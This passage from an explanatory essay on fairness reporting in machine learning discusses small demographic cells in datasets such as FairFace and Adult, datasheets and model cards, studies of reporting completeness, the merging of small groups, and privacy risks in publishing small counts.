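| Too small to judge | Among others, Middle Eastern women over 70, with 22 training images and probably about three for validation |

If a model classified all three of those validation images correctly, the exact 95% interval for its accuracy would still run from 29% to 100%. The reported results may also come from a model trained on more images than the first row lists, because Kärkkäinen and Joo report more images than the public files contain.

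For the other three datasets, one line each is enough to state what a researcher cannot report:

- MNIST: the writers' sex, exact age or schooling, even with QMNIST's writer records.
- Fashion-MNIST: results for men's, women's or children's products.
- CIFAR-10: any demographic composition or demographic fairness result.

### Four sentences to rewrite

The same information helps correct common claims. The CIFAR-10 accuracy figures below are invented, and the others come from the datasets and studies described above.

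| Misleading | More accurate |
|---|---|
| "FairFace is demographically balanced." | "FairFace's seven perceived race groups each make up 11% to 19% of the training images. Its age groups are very uneven, with 30 times as many people in their twenties as over 70." |
| "The model is fair on CIFAR-10." | "The model's accuracy ranged from 81% for cats to 95% for trucks. CIFAR-10 cannot show whether the model treats groups of people equally." |
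| "The model works better for women than for men on Adult." | "The model is right for 88.0% of women and 74.2% of men, but always answering 'below $50,000' is right for 88.6% and 68.8%. The model finds about three in ten high earners of either sex." |
| "The method is robust to demographic shift." | "Women made up 10% of the training rows and half of the test rows, with the data within each sex unchanged. Accuracy was 82.8%, compared with about 79% for a constant answer." |

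The third and fourth rewrites are longer because they include the baseline. If space is short, the full checklist could move to an appendix, but the baseline belongs next to the claim.

### Datasheets and model cards

Two kinds of document cover part of the checklist. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset answer a set of questions about it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, ask whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age or gender groups, how it identifies them and how they are distributed. Other questions cover missing information, errors, the removal of examples and whether anyone could identify individuals. The makers should also state whether they kept the raw data, since others could use it to undo a filter.

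*Wake Vision* (2024), a dataset for detecting people in images, answers the question about subpopulations well. It calls its age and gender labels "perceived", names the earlier project that supplied them, and says that they are for testing a model's fairness and not for training. *Healthsheet* (2022), a datasheet adapted for medical data, makes the question about labels more specific by asking who assigned each category and whether it came from the patient, an investigator, a database or a health record.

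A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) ask for results for each group and each intersectional group, with confidence intervals where possible. They recommend that race and gender labels be either self-identified or clearly marked as perceived. If the training data are secret, the card should still give basic details of how groups are distributed in them.

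Neither document explicitly asks for the target labels within each group, so a datasheet or model card can be complete and still omit the base rates. A reader can sometimes recover them. The example card for a smile detector gives several error rates for each group, and with these

p / (1 − p) = precision / (1 − precision) × FPR / TPR

where p is the group's base rate, and FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. For women in Le Quy and colleagues' model, precision is 46%, FPR is 4.8% and TPR is 31.9%. The right side is 0.128, which gives a base rate of 11.4%, the same as in the table for Adult.

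That example card also shows how easily details can be left out, since its training data section lists only the training split of CelebA, with no counts by age or gender. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they suggest outside audits as well. Gebru and colleagues likewise say that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains.

### How often papers give these details

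The most direct evidence comes from Simson and colleagues, who examined 280 uses of tabular datasets in 142 fairness papers published up to June 2021. Of these, 262 involved a prediction task:

| Detail | Share of prediction experiments |
|---|---|
| Too little information to reconstruct the target label | 16% |
| Too little information to reconstruct the protected attributes | 9% |
| Input features missing or only guessable | 50% |

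Source code was available for 39% of the 280 uses. The researchers checked the papers, their appendices and any code they could find, so short main texts alone don't explain these gaps. Reporting may have improved since 2021. Their follow-up on papers from 2023 covered only the choice of datasets and attributes, which had changed little apart from the arrival of folktables.

Simson and colleagues then tested whether such details matter, using Bank Marketing, a dataset of calls in which a Portuguese bank offered deposits. Nine papers had used it in seven setups, which differed in the version of the file, the protected attribute and how they divided people into groups. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each setup and ranked them. The average rank correlation between setups was 0.75 for F1, a score that combines precision with the true positive rate. For the gap between groups, it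 was 0.04, so a model could rank among the fairest in one setup and among the least fair in another.

The second figure probably overstates the effect of careless preprocessing. Some setups compare age groups while others compare people by job or marital status, and a model that is fair by age need not be fair by marital status. The gap is also noisy. The researchers call it the equalised odds difference, but they calculate it only from true positive rates, which depend on the few customers who accepted the offer. Rankings by demographic parity, which uses every customer, were more stable.

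The effect of preprocessing on census data varies. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) reports that removing incomplete rows from Adult's training data raised the share of positive labels only slightly, from 24.08% to 24.89%. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) applied four preprocessing settings to newer census data. The difference in positive predictions between the sexes changed significantly in California but not in Connecticut or Utah. Researchers therefore can't assume that a filter that was harmless on one dataset will be harmless on another.

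Dataset documentation has similar gaps. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 38 of them about people. Only 15% of those 38 indicated whether individuals or subpopulations were identifiable. None of the 100 explained what happens to older versions. A page could fail the check even if the accompanying paper had the information, but many users see only the page.

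Website design had a large effect on whether dataset pages included summary statistics. Every Kaggle and OpenML page had them, and no Hugging Face page did. A site could presumably also produce label counts by group once someone marks the sensitive columns. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because answering the questions makes a dataset's creators think about their choices, but that objection is weaker for simple counts.

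*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that introduce datasets, using the fields of Croissant, a machine-readable format for dataset documentation. Of the 102 papers checked by hand, 95% described limitations and 74% described known biases, but only 43% described the annotators' demographics and 13% explained how missing data was handled. Some of these gaps are reasonable because many of the datasets are not about people. Still, general warnings were much more common than the specific facts a reader needs to act on them.

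NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required a Croissant file with these fields for every dataset submission in 2026. Such requirements may help, since *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) found that from 2022 to 2024, dataset papers at CVPR, a computer vision conference with no strict policy on datasheets, were the least likely to include annotation guidelines and quality checks. However, none of Croissant's 30 fields is for label counts by group, so researchers could fill in all of them without giving a base rate.

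Better reporting also doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce a result. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) notes that most studies of checklists measure what authors report, and that reproduction often remains difficult even with code and data. The checklist above works best when accompanied by the code that turns the original file into the final table.

*Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) describes two further remedies. One is a collection of 44 datasets with default preprocessing, whose users must state any departure from the defaults. The other is a multiverse analysis, which repeats an experiment under every plausible combination of choices and reports the whole range of results. This makes "fairness hacking", or picking the evaluation that makes a model look fair, much harder.

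### Merging small groups

Researchers often avoid small cells by combining or deleting them. Simson and colleagues found that, of 59 papers on COMPAS that explained how they handled race, 38 deleted some groups, 20 merged some and one kept all six. This left 53 papers with just two groups.

Merging small categories makes estimates more precise. Even if all 45 high earners in Adult's "Other" race category were test examples, a true positive rate near 30% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Merging "Other" with the Black and American Indian categories gives 632 high earners and a margin of less than four points. This combination seems natural because the three categories have almost the same base rate. Merging also keeps everyone in the analysis, unlike deletion.

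The argument against merging the groups is that similar base rates don't imply similar error rates. Suppose a model correctly identifies 32% of the high earners among Black people and American Indians but only 10% of those in the "Other" category. Its true positive rate for the merged group would be 30%, which would hide the low rate for "Other". Combining everyone who is not white is worse, because Asian people and Pacific Islanders make up 37% of that group's high earners and so strongly affect its true positive rate.

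Simson and colleagues also warn that if fairness researchers routinely drop small minorities, developers of real systems may feel free to do the same. The practice limits research on intersectional groups too, because these groups disappear from the data once one of their attributes is simplified. In Simson's later work, asking laypeople for input on how to build a model was particularly effective at preventing groups from being omitted.

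Merging groups is reasonable for a main result if the researcher decides which ones to merge before seeing the errors and also publishes each original group's count and result, with its interval. The separate results may be too uncertain to interpret alone, but other researchers can combine them with results from new data. More papers on Adult would not help, since they all reuse the same 45 people.

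### Publishing small cells

Separate counts create another problem when the data are private. Suppose a hospital reports one patient in a cell defined by sex, race and age, and this patient has the positive label. Anyone who knows she was in the study now knows her diagnosis. A cell of five people who all have the positive label reveals just as much about each of them.

The first item on the checklist adds to the risk. If a cell has 41 people and 13 positive labels before a filter, and 40 people and 12 positive labels after it, the table shows that the person removed had the positive label. Hiding only the smallest cell does not help if the table also gives totals, because a reader can subtract the other cells from the total to recover the hidden count.

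These arguments have little weight for Adult and FairFace, because both are already public row by row and readers could calculate a table of counts themselves. When the rows are public, the files pose a greater risk than the counts. Fabris and colleagues point out that COMPAS contains obvious identifiers beside each defendant's race and criminal history, which makes it trivial to find out who they are.

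Detailed figures matter for private data because rounding can hide whether a group is present. *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (2023) describes extracts from public census data, which the Census Bureau prepares under a law that protects respondents' identities. Its datasheet gives the combined share of American Indians, Alaska Natives and Native Hawaiians in the Massachusetts extract as 0%. A reader can't tell from that figure alone whether the extract includes a few people from these groups or none.

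Mitchell and colleagues suggest consulting privacy and legal experts, and mention differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person has much effect on the published figures. Noise with a standard deviation of three people changes a cell of 2,972 by about 0.1%, but it can double a cell of three or reduce it to zero, so it protects small groups by making their counts unreliable.

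For a small group, a range such as "1 to 9" is often a better compromise, provided the totals are also rounded enough that readers can't work out the exact count by subtraction. Readers can still see that the group is present but too small to measure a model's accuracy on it, whether it has three people or eight. If harm to the group is a serious concern, an auditor bound by confidentiality can examine the individual records.
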